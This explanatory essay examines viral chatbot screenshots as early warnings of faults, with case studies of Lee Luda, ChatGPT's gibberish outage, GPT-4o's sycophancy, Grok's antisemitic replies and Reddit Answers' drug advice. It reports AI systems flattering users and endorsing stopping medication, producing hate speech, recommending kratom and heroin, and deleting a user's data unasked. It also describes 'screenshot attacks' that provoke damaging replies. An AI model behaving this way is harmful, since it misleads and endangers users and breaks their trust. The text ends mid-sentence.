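# Viral screenshots as early warning of chatbot misbehaviour

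## What does a chatbot screenshot show, and what does it leave out?

Millions of people use chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Some of the replies they get are false, offensive or dangerous. Users who receive such a reply often post a screenshot, an image of part of the conversation, on a social network, and a few of these posts spread widely. These posts can be how people outside the conversation, including the developer, first learn of a fault, so researchers have begun to study them as a form of early warning.

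An early case is Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, which the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab launched on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The company had built it from messages between couples on the Korean app KakaoTalk, some 100 billion of them according to The Korea Times (2021), though PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started ‘really hating’ lesbians* (2021) gives 10 billion. Luda drew more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80 percent of them teenagers. Users then began to share screenshots. In one the chatbot claimed to hate Black people, and in another it called lesbians "creepy". The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021) describes a flood of complaints, of which outsiders could see only the screenshots. Scatter Lab apologised on 11 January 2021 and took Luda offline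 that week.

### How a reply comes about

Those screenshots showed a message and an answer. A chatbot's answer also depends on other inputs, and today's chatbots have many more of them than earlier ones did.

The words in a chatbot screenshot come from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how likely each word is to follow the words before it. Two screenshots that name the same model may come from versions that behave differently. GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, went through five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Two people using the same version may also be connected to servers that are set up differently. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an error in August 2025 that sent about 0.8 percent of the requests for one Claude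 model to servers configured for another purpose, and some people got worse answers while others noticed nothing.

The service inserts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps include one at the start of every conversation, and the company revises the text from time to time. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which applies in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

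A single line in the system prompt can decide a reply. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compares the prompts of two successive models. The older model's prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current president. Willison explains that the model would otherwise have denied this, because its knowledge ended too early. The newer model knew the fact from training, and Anthropic dropped the line. A model's prompt can also change while its name stays the same. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Claude Haiku 4.5 has one prompt from October 2025 and another from January 2026.

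A screenshot can also leave out the user's own settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* explains that custom instructions, a user's standing requests, apply immediately to all of that user's chats. Instructions attached to a project, a workspace for related chats, override them. Someone could tell ChatGPT to answer every question with contempt, ask for a pasta recipe, and post an unedited screenshot of the reply. Memory can also affect replies, and the user may have forgotten about it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that can shape a reply. ChatGPT may list the sources it used below the reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may omit some of the factors.

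The model also receives the earlier turns of the conversation, which can affect its answer. Willison records that Claude's system prompt for Opus 4.7 requires it to treat every later request in a conversation with extreme caution once it has refused one on child safety grounds. A harmless question asked after such a refusal may therefore get a wary answer, which will look absurd in a screenshot that starts at that question.

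If the chatbot searches the web, the text it finds also becomes part of its input. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a study of ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, Hannah Sheahan (2026) describes a user who felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. The chatbot relied on out-of-date pages, named a different earthquake, and kept to its answer when the user objected. The search query may also depend on the user, since OpenAI says that memory can add details such as a location or a diet.

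From all this text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Before the pick, Anthropic discards the least likely words, keeping the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The software adds the chosen word to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next one. Suppose at one point in a reply about a medicine, "safe" has a probability of 0.97 and "unsafe" 0.03. Among a hundred users with identical conversations, about three will get "unsafe", and the rest of their reply will continue from that word. Most people who then try the same question will get "safe", which makes the claim harder to test.

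Hidden context is the name used here for whatever shaped a reply but does not appear in the screenshot.

### What screenshots, share links and logs preserve

The text of a conversation, or transcript, can survive in three forms: a screenshot, a share link, or a record on the developer's servers. A share link is a web address created by the chatbot service that opens a stored copy of the conversation. The table uses ChatGPT as the example for share links. Its last column describes what a developer could record, since all of this material passes through its systems, but what is actually stored varies by company.

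| What shaped the reply | Screenshot | ChatGPT share link | Developer's server log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns | Those inside the frame | All turns up to the moment of sharing, or a single reply | All turns, until deletion |
| Model version | At most a model name, if the frame includes it | Not among the contents OpenAI lists | Yes, if stored with the chat |
| System prompt | No | Not among the contents OpenAI lists | Yes, if the developer keeps dated versions |
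| Custom instructions | No | No | Yes, if stored as they stood at the time |
| Memory | At most the list of sources below the reply | No list of sources | Yes, if stored as it stood at the time |
| Retrieved web text | At most the links in the reply | At most the links in the reply | Yes, if stored with the chat |
| Random sampling | Only the words that came out | Only the words that came out | Usually only the words that came out |

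OpenAI introduced share links partly to replace screenshots, a method its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* calls "old and burdensome". Links carry more than screenshots. A link shared from the main menu shows every prompt and reply in the conversation, though one shared from the button on a single reply may open that reply alone. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account leaves out later messages unless the user updates it, hides the user's name by default and can be deleted at any time, while a link made in a company's ChatGPT workspace opens only for members of that workspace. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, whose work on public posts is discussed below, use both links and screenshots. They call share links highly reliable evidence because nobody can doctor them, a claim that needs some qualification, and they value screenshots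 for the commentary that users often post alongside.

Server copies of chats can also be deleted. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that the company keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, with legal, security and de-identified exceptions. It may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days, and these stay out of the user's history unless the user saves them. If a user posts a screenshot and then deletes the chat, the fullest record of what happened may therefore be gone within 30 days.

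### From the post to the developer

The user chooses where the screenshot begins and ends, writes a caption and posts it, and followers see it first. Other people copy the image into their own posts, sometimes with a new caption and no link to the original, and a journalist may eventually write about it. These stages are easy to trace for the chatbot Luda. On 14 January 2021, PinkNews showed its readers a post from four days earlier. The same day, The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) repeated a reply that the Korean news agency Yonhap had reported from a user's chat, so its English-speaking readers were at least two steps away from the conversation.

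A developer's staff may see the post at any of these stages, or learn of it when a reporter asks for comment. Readers of a ChatGPT share page can reach the company more directly by selecting "Report conversation" to send a complaint about the text on the screen. Even after complaints reach a developer, their cause can be unclear. During its server troubles in August 2025, Anthropic knew that online complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to any particular change it had made.

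Because posts multiply in this way, this section distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is one public post that claims a chatbot misbehaved, whether or not the claim is true. An incident is a distinct event of misbehaviour that someone has checked and found credible. If forty people post the same image of a chatbot recommending a poisonous mushroom, there are forty reports and at most one incident. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of chatbot and coding-agent transcripts on the social network X, makes a similar distinction, counting a case as an incident only after scoring the evidence and removing duplicates. Other collections use the words differently. The *Chatbot users* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, lists Luda as a single incident with 11 reports, where each report is a published article.

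Posts also differ in whether the user provoked the behaviour. A provoked output is a striking reply that the user deliberately sought through role-play, leading questions or attempts to get past the safeguards. Willison describes a popular technique he calls a "screenshot attack", in which the user demands a yes or no answer to a controversial question and the one-word reply makes a damaging image. Anthropic now tells Claude in its system prompt that it may decline to give such a short answer and explain why.

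A spontaneous fault, by contrast, appears in ordinary use without the user seeking it. In one of Sheahan's cases, for example, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. The chatbot supplied code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user reported that all the data was gone.

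Many cases are harder to classify. Luda made some of its worst remarks when users asked it directly about minorities, and an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes a dispute over whether Scatter Lab should have filtered such replies or the users who misused the chatbot were to blame. Both can be true, because a user who goes looking for a bad reply can find a fault that ordinary users would also encounter.

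### How else a developer learns of a fault

Public posts are useful as a warning only to the extent that they add to what the developer can find out without them. The developer does much of its checking before release. OpenAI says it checks a new version of a ChatGPT model through automated tests on prepared questions, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety tests, and a trial with a small share of users. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through these checks and was still sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses.

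Each check failed for a different reason. The model did well on the prepared tests, but none of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on direct harm from malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users in the trial seemed to like the new version. The users' approval was perhaps the most misleading signal, since people tend to like flattery.

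A newer method brings tests closer to real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply, having the new model write another, and searching the results for misbehaviour. The aim is to estimate the base rate, or how often a behaviour occurs among all conversations. OpenAI measures its rates per message, and gives 10 in 100,000 as an illustration. Any such rate needs a denominator, the total number of conversations (or messages) in which the behaviour could have occurred. Ten screenshots of the same insult could come from a hundred conversations or a hundred million, and usually only the developer knows which.

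However, OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled 100 million messages a day, a fault that occurred once in a million messages would be well below that threshold but still reach about a hundred people a day, any of whom might post it. The simulation also uses conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and past conversations may not resemble what people will ask of a new product.

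After a chatbot is released, software can search its live traffic for faults. Sheahan used AI models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, and then to judge whether the chatbot had caused it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. The method found some faults that users seemed not to have noticed. It would probably be worse at finding faults that please users, such as flattery, because it starts by looking for displeasure.

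Feedback buttons and support requests depend on the user to act. A "thumbs down" shows the developer that a user was disappointed, but often not why, and OpenAI found that this kind of data can favour agreeable replies. A support request usually has more detail, but it describes one user's problem and arrives among many others. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints of early August 2025 from the normal variation in user feedback. Its privacy rules also limited its engineers' ability to read the conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback.

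## Have user posts exposed real faults before the developer acted?

In at least four cases since 2024, users publicised a chatbot's fault before the company had finished fixing it, and the company then changed its product. It is harder to establish what the posts contributed, because accounts of such cases tend to merge the claims that the posts came first, that they told the developer something new, and that they made the developer act.

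Suppose a user posts a screenshot of a dangerous reply at noon, and the developer withdraws the model at three. If an engineer had spotted the same fault at ten, the post did not come first. If she learned of it at one from an automatic alert, without having seen the post, the post came first but was not how she found out. She may also have known at ten but failed to persuade her managers, who agreed to act only at two, when journalists began calling about the post. In that case the post led to the withdrawal, even though the company already knew about the fault.

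Timestamps can show whether a user's post came before the developer acted. Whether staff already knew about the fault, and why they decided to act, are harder to establish because outsiders rarely see the evidence. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct when OpenAI learned that people were growing emotionally attached to ChatGPT. They arranged the company's public statements chronologically, but wrote that they could make no claims about what it knew internally.

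### ChatGPT's nonsense replies, February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started to answer ordinary questions with gibberish, and users posted screenshots, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT gone berserk giving nonsensical responses*. OpenAI's public log, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), begins at 23:40 (apparently UTC) with a notice that staff were investigating "reports of unexpected responses". Seven minutes later, they had identified the problem and were working on it. The log lists ChatGPT as operating normally at 07:14 the next morning, but Gizmodo puts the recovery nine hours later.

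The fault was in the step where the software picks the next word. A language model handles words and parts of words as numbers, called tokens. OpenAI had introduced an optimisation that day, and the programs doing the arithmetic returned incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics processors, the chips that run the model. ChatGPT therefore picked slightly wrong numbers, which produced the wrong words.

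The wording of the first notice is good evidence that users' complaints reached OpenAI before it said anything publicly. The company does not say whether the complaints were public posts, support requests or both. It also gives only the date the fault began, so the delay before the first complaint is unknown.

The engineers probably learned nothing new from the complaints. Seven minutes is a short time to trace an arithmetic error from strange replies. They may already have been looking into it, or they may have immediately suspected the change they had just made. "Identified" may also have meant less than a full explanation, which OpenAI published about a day later. As for the third claim, OpenAI would surely have repaired a chatbot that produced nonsense even if nobody had posted about it, so the posts can at most have sped up the work.

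Outsiders could see the misbehaviour in the screenshots but could learn almost nothing from them about its cause. Even after OpenAI published its explanation, a user of the forum LessWrong asked in *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT* what it meant, and the person who replied could only guess.

### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best documented of the four cases. Complaints about flattery had started before that version existed. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* links them to an earlier update, on 27 March, and describes Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes complaining that ChatGPT was relentlessly chipper and failed to challenge bad ideas. Ars Technica also covered the complaints in an article that Creative Collaboration reposted on 21 April (*Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot’s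 relentlessly positive tone*, 2025).

OpenAI had also received private warnings. A New York Times investigation, republished in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), found that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders got a wave of puzzling emails in March. The senders felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them.

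OpenAI began to release the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The Decoder reported at the time that Altman praised its intelligence and personality but admitted that it still "glazes too much" (flatters excessively) and promised a fix. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) dates his response to the Friday. Most users could have had the new version for no more than a day by then, so he may have been responding partly to complaints about the old one.

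Over the weekend the examples became more alarming. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a Reddit screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication. In another exchange, it appeared to reassure a user who had chosen to save a toaster over three cows and two cats. On Sunday 27 April, Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous model that took about 24 hours. The medication screenshot is consistent with what OpenAI later admitted about the update, but the company did not authenticate any particular image.

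The flattery had come from training. In one stage, the model writes replies, each reply receives several scores, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

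OpenAI said that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and that some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that none of this work was part of its pre-launch checks. The company later called its decision to launch despite its expert testers' unease "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on what those testers said. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which draws on the New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the candidate model, known internally as "HH", found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. According to the article, management approved it anyway because people in the trial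 came back to it more often.

On either account, staff had doubts before the public saw the model, so the posts came before the fix but after the first internal warning. If The Decoder is right, users also repeated a diagnosis the company already had, whereas on OpenAI's account they identified a problem its testers had only sensed.

Unlike the trial figures, the screenshots let people other than the target read the flattery itself. A stranger who reads the medication screenshot can see the danger in the reply even if the recipient enjoyed it. OpenAI could have learned the same from conversations in its own records if anyone had been looking for it.

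Public reaction and trial results could both have been accurate. The blogger Sean Goedecke noted that opinion on Twitter was overwhelmingly negative but that the developers who post there do not represent most of OpenAI's users.

The claim that the posts made OpenAI act has better support. Internal doubts had not stopped the launch, but the company reversed it four days later, after usage data had come in and a public outcry had begun. The Decoder attributes the reversal to the outcry. In its detailed account, OpenAI refers more generally to early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", but its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ends by thanking everyone who had spoken up. Altman had also publicly promised a fix before the company's two days of monitoring were over. The posts probably worked mainly as pressure, making it harder for OpenAI to keep a model that some employees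 already had misgivings about.

Under that pressure, OpenAI removed only the most extreme version. According to The Decoder, it went back to the March model, which also had sycophancy problems and had drawn user complaints for weeks. A slower change had begun almost a year earlier. Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT had been rising since GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

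### Grok's antisemitic replies, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when a user types "@grok" in a post. When it began praising Hitler in July 2025, anyone who doubted a screenshot could therefore open the original reply and read the thread around it, as long as the post was still up.

xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), puts the start of the fault at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, when a change to code outside the language model reintroduced a set of old instructions. Staff noticed "undesired responses" the next morning. By then Grok was producing antisemitic posts, in some cases without any prompting, and at one point it called itself "MechaHitler". The full statement, which a Dutch-language page reproduces under the title *Groks instructies*, adds that xAI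 switched the chatbot off on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the change.

The first public acknowledgement came that night, when the Grok account posted that xAI knew about the posts and was working to remove them, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). At that stage, NPR linked the behaviour to an update from the previous weekend. On the Wednesday, Musk blamed the chatbot's excessive compliance with users, and xAI gave its detailed explanation late on Friday.

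xAI attributed the behaviour to three of the restored instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, matching the tone meant producing more of it. xAI identified these instructions through experiments, including ablations, in which engineers remove parts of a system and observe how its behaviour changes. After deleting the instructions, the company tested the fix on simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered the behaviour. Public threads are useful for such tests because they preserve the earlier posts that shaped a reply, which a cropped screenshot may omit.

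xAI describes a thorough routine of tests before release. It tests the language model alone, then the model connected to X, and it tries the system prompt against the range of personas found there. However, the faulty change was made elsewhere in the code, and xAI does not say whether it went through any of these tests. The company added new monitoring and new pre-release steps afterwards, which suggests that it had found a gap.

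It is unclear whether users posted about Grok's offensive replies before xAI discovered them. Each reply was public from the moment Grok posted it, so users and staff could have seen it at the same time, and xAI does not say who noticed first. The evidence that users supplied information is firmer. In describing its normal operations, xAI calls feedback from X users "a significant help to monitoring". *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (The Post Millennial, 2025) quotes the company's apology, which thanks those whose feedback helped "to identify the abuse". The thanks may be partly courtesy, and finding the cause still required access to xAI's code.

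The publicity probably contributed to the shutdown, though perhaps not in the way that people who posted examples had intended. xAI says it switched Grok off "due to increased abusive usage". As the first replies spread, more people presumably tried to see what else they could make the chatbot say. By the afternoon, the examples on X probably included both spontaneous faults and outputs that users had provoked, and both gave the company reason to switch Grok off.

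The evidence became harder to check after xAI deleted many of the posts. The Daily Dot's *Grok went on racist rampage across X* (2025) notes that Grok then denied having made them, so screenshots mattered more after the shutdown. The posts also affected the next version, Grok 4. It has no surname, and when users asked for one, it searched the web and sometimes found the viral "MechaHitler" joke, according to an xAI notice quoted by Willison (2025).

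This was the second such failure in two months. In May, Grok began bringing up South African politics at random after what xAI called an unauthorised change. Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* reports that the company took nearly two days to explain it and promised to improve transparency and reliability. Any steps xAI took after the outcry did not prevent another faulty change in July.

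### Reddit Answers and dangerous drugs, October 2025

Reddit Answers is a chatbot that draws on Reddit users' posts. In October 2025 the Reddit app was also showing its answers below people's discussions, without being asked, under the label "Related Answers". 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* describes one that appeared below a discussion in the medical forum r/FamilyMedicine and offered ways to manage pain without opioids. It suggested kratom, a herbal extract that US health authorities warn can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. The first post that the answer cited urged readers to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom.

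A moderator reported Reddit Answers' behaviour in a forum where moderators discuss problems with the site. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes the post, in which the moderator describes asking about the medical uses of heroin. One answer warned about addiction and linked to sources of help, but another led to a post whose writer claimed that heroin had saved their life. According to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin*, the moderator also got potentially dangerous advice about fever in newborn babies, mixed with some accurate advice.

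The kratom answer was a spontaneous fault, since the app showed it to people who had not asked for anything. The heroin answer, which made the headlines, came when the moderator was checking for bad advice. But the moderator asked a plain question without trying to trick the app, and an ordinary user in pain might well ask the same thing.

Around 16 October a Reddit employee told the moderators that the company had "made some changes to where Answers appears based on this feedback". A spokesperson told 404 Media that Related Answers on sensitive topics would no longer appear on discussion pages. These replies link the fix to the complaint more directly than anything OpenAI or xAI wrote about their own cases. The moderators had told Reddit that they could not flag a bad answer or switch the feature off. A public post may have been their most effective way to report the problem, which makes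 it more likely that the company did not already know about it.

All three claims remain somewhat uncertain. Reddit did not say in the quoted replies when the fault began, what caused it or what tests the product had passed, so it may have had an earlier internal warning. 404 Media's enquiry may also have sped up the response, although the employee credited the moderators.

The fix was also narrow. Reddit announced a change to where the answers appeared but did not say that it had corrected them, so anyone who asked Reddit Answers about pain may still have received the same advice. The moderators of r/FamilyMedicine kept a notice at the top of their forum telling users to disregard anything from Reddit Answers.

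### The cases nobody hears about

People know about these four cases because the posts spread and a company or a journalist wrote about what happened next. Many other outcomes leave little trace. A developer that finds and repairs a fault before anyone posts about it has little reason to say so. A real fault may appear in a post that few people read, or an engineer may spend a week on a screenshot that turns out to be forged.

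Without those outcomes, nobody can work out how well user posts serve as a warning. Suppose a developer's staff examine 1,000 alarming posts in a year. Ten reveal real faults that the company did not know about, and four of those ten become famous. Someone who looks only at the famous ones will conclude that viral posts are nearly always right, although 99 percent of the posts examined revealed no new fault. If the product had 200 serious faults that year, the posts also missed 95 percent of them. These figures are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. Four successes show that posts can expose a fault in time to matter, but not how often they do.

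Public catalogues of AI failures do not solve the problem, because they often depend on news coverage. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that lists the Reddit case as *Reddit AI Chatbot Recommends Dangerous Drug Use* and links it to press articles. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and its reasons for classing the event as an incident. A similar answer that no journalist noticed would have been much less likely to get an entry.

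The surviving accounts also come largely from the developers, who have an interest in appearing watchful and responsive, and their first version may be incomplete. OpenAI published its detailed explanation of the GPT-4o episode within days, but the clearer account of the testers' warning emerged more than six months later. By then the New York Times had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Similar interviews with xAI or Reddit employees might also change the conclusions about the second and third claims in those cases.

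The known successes are also unusually easy to recognise. Readers could see without statistics that something was wrong when a chatbot produced gibberish, praised Hitler or recommended heroin. Anthropic's server errors in August 2025 were also real, and users complained about them online, but the errors mostly made some users' answers worse than usual. Any chatbot gives a poor answer now and then, so no single screenshot could have shown that the service had a new fault.

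## Which conversations get posted, and which never do?

Almost everything that people type to a chatbot stays between them and the company that runs it. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, cites an OpenAI count of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. Dai and colleagues examined three years of posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT and found a median of 107 a day, excluding very short posts and those with almost no comments. That is about one post for every 24 million messages. The comparison is crude because it sets one month's traffic against three years of posts and ignores every other forum, but even a hundred times as many posts would be a tiny sample of the messages.

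Some chatbot faults are far more likely than others to appear in viral screenshots, so the screenshots are not a random sample. For strangers to see a fault, the user has to notice it, think the reply worth posting and feel free to post it. A social network then has to show the post to people who do not already follow the user.

### Noticing the fault

People notice when a chatbot insults them, but they often miss a wrong answer because they tend to ask about things they do not know. A student who asks for a summary of a novel she has not read cannot tell that the chatbot has changed the ending.

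Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at what users wrote right after a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 368,644 such exchanges, users asked for evidence or disputed the answer 28.7 percent of the time. Nearly a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a written-out web address, so users had little to check.

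Users questioned 30.3 percent of the answers in conversations they had made public through share links, and 25.2 percent in a collection of ChatGPT logs from people who had agreed to release them. People may be more inclined to share a conversation in which they caught the chatbot making a mistake. But the two collections cover different chatbots and were gathered differently, so the gap may have nothing to do with sharing.

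The study did not test whether the answers were right. A user who carried on may have looked the answer up elsewhere, or seen the mistake and not bothered to mention it. The count also excludes anyone who closed the window without replying. Still, if most users raise no visible objection to what a chatbot tells them, a plausible error has a good chance of going unnoticed and therefore never being posted.

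### Finding it worth posting

Most of the faults that users notice are too dull to show anyone. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) lists humour, comment and the wish to keep evidence among the reasons people share images of other people's posts. The paper does not cover chatbot conversations, but the same motives probably apply. A user whose chatbot threatens them or claims to be conscious has all three motives, because the reply is funny or frightening, it is easy to comment on, and the user may want proof that it happened.

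Novelty also affects what gets posted. Dai and colleagues treat each post as a sign of what users feel is "worth posting about" at the time, and cite earlier research that links posting to novelty and strong emotion. On r/ChatGPT, posts about particular uses such as programming and role-playing games became less common over the three years, although ChatGPT was still gaining users. Some of those discussions may have moved to specialist forums. But people also stop remarking on things they have got used to, which can include faults. Once invented quotations are familiar, for example, a user who catches a chatbot making one up probably just looks for the real one instead of posting about it. A developer who saw fewer such posts might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

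In *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) used software to find ChatGPT screenshots posted on Twitter up to May 2023 and extract 507,714 exchanges from them. They sorted 6,553 of these exchanges, drawn from 14 languages, by hand. The largest group, 35.6 percent, resembled web searches, and another 22.0 percent concerned work or creative tasks. In 26.4 percent, the user asked for something personal or subjective, such as the chatbot's preferences. That share seems high, though many users were still trying out a new product. The researchers had no matching sample of conversations that people kept to themselves, and they warn that the screenshots may show only a fraction of real use.

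Many ordinary failures do reach the public, at least through written complaints. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, and found that people complained most often about performance, ahead of safety, privacy and bias. The sample started from top-ranking posts, so even popular discussions evidently include mundane complaints. But someone can complain in one sentence that a chatbot keeps getting dates wrong, whereas a screenshot of a wrong date needs an explanation before others can see the problem. Dull faults may therefore be better represented in written complaints than in screenshots.

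### Being free to post

Some users recognise a serious fault and still keep it to themselves. A woman who asks about a miscarriage and gets a cruel answer may not want her friends to know that she asked. A lawyer who pastes in a client's contract, or a nurse who pastes in a patient's notes, may be forbidden to show the result to anyone. Zu cites OpenAI figures showing that non-work uses made up more than 70 percent of consumer activity on ChatGPT in July 2025. The rest is still a good deal of work that people may be unable to show.

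Cropping a screenshot does not always keep private details out of it. If the chatbot missed a dangerous combination of medicines, the user has to reveal the medicines to show the mistake.

Researchers cannot easily measure what people withhold. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations gathered from public share links, warns that users probably share the ones they consider appropriate or valuable. Zu expects public conversations to contain more expressions of opinion than private ones, "because sharing introduces an audience". The difference matters for faults too, since someone asking a chatbot to draft a letter to the tax office is unlikely to have an audience in mind.

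A few researchers have avoided the problem by collecting people's complete chat histories. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported all their ChatGPT conversations for payment, 202,590 in total, or about 160 each. Presumably nobody would have thought of posting most of these. However, participants had to be willing to share their histories, so people with the most to hide probably stayed away.

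### Spreading beyond the user's followers

Zaki and colleagues explain that social networks rank posts largely by likes, comments and shares, so a post that gets quick reactions reaches more people. They cite a study by Connolly, who found that content goes viral across networks when users adapt it and give it new meanings, rather than just reposting it. A one-line threat from a chatbot is easier to adapt than a conversation in which the chatbot takes forty turns to talk someone into a bad investment, even though the longer conversation may do more harm.

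A famous name also makes a conversation more likely to be posted. Murayama and colleagues counted 4,376,767 tweets about ChatGPT, against 25,871 about Microsoft's Bing Chat and 5,249 about the search chatbot Perplexity. ChatGPT had been out longer than Bing Chat and had far more users, so these figures do not show how much fame raises the chance that a given fault is posted. Fame probably has some effect, because readers who have used ChatGPT will recognise the screen and want to know whether the same thing could happen to them. Few people would care if a small insurance company's chatbot made the same mistake.

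Journalists and researchers then choose from what has spread. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that news coverage favours cases that are novel, emotional or centred on a person. Their own search of X did not rely on the news, but it only found posts that contained an image or a share link, mentioned AI, and included either a word connected with deception or misbehaviour or one that expressed a reaction such as shock or fear. It would probably have missed a disturbing chatbot reply posted with the caption "hm". Such a search also cannot find screenshots sent to friends in private messages.

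### What this does to the numbers

The expected number of posts about a fault is a product:

posts = conversations affected × share noticed × share thought worth posting × share the user feels free to post

The figures in this table are invented. Each share is a fraction of the cases left after the previous step. Total views are the number of posts multiplied by the average number of people who see each one. Because the shares multiply, modest differences between two faults can produce a huge difference in what the public sees.

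| | Chatbot insults the user | Chatbot gives a slightly wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations affected | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share noticed | 95% | 5% |
| Of those, share thought worth posting | 20% | 10% |
| Of those, share the user feels free to post | 50% | 20% |
| Posts | 950 | 10 |

The two faults are equally common, but the insult produces 95 times as many posts. If each post about an insult reached 2,000 people on average and each post about a dose reached 100, the insult posts would get 1.9 million views in total and the dose posts would get 1,000. Most people would conclude that the chatbot was rude, and hardly any of them would know that it was also dangerous.

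Nobody knows the three shares, so a developer can't divide the number of posts by them to estimate how many cases occurred. For subtle faults, the shares may be close to zero. In the table, only one wrong dose in a thousand leads to a post. At that rate, a fault that had affected 500 people would produce half a post on average, so the absence of posts would be very weak evidence that the chatbot was safe.

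### Why provoked outputs outnumber spontaneous faults

Many people go looking for faults, and they notice and post them much more easily than users who run into one by accident. They are waiting for the faulty reply, they often want it in order to post it, and a conversation set up for that purpose seldom contains anything private.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot commits 100 spontaneous faults in one week and users post 1 percent of them, which gives one post. In the same week, users trying to get a striking reply succeed 10,000 times and post 5 percent of the results, which gives 500 posts. Of the 501 posts, 99.8 percent show provoked outputs.

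Most of this comes from the number of attempts rather than from the users' eagerness to post. There are 100 times as many provoked outputs, and users are five times as likely to post each one, so the ratio is 500 to 1. Even if every single victim of a spontaneous fault posted about it, there would be 100 such posts against 500. In general, if N is the number of outputs of a given kind and q is the fraction that users post, then

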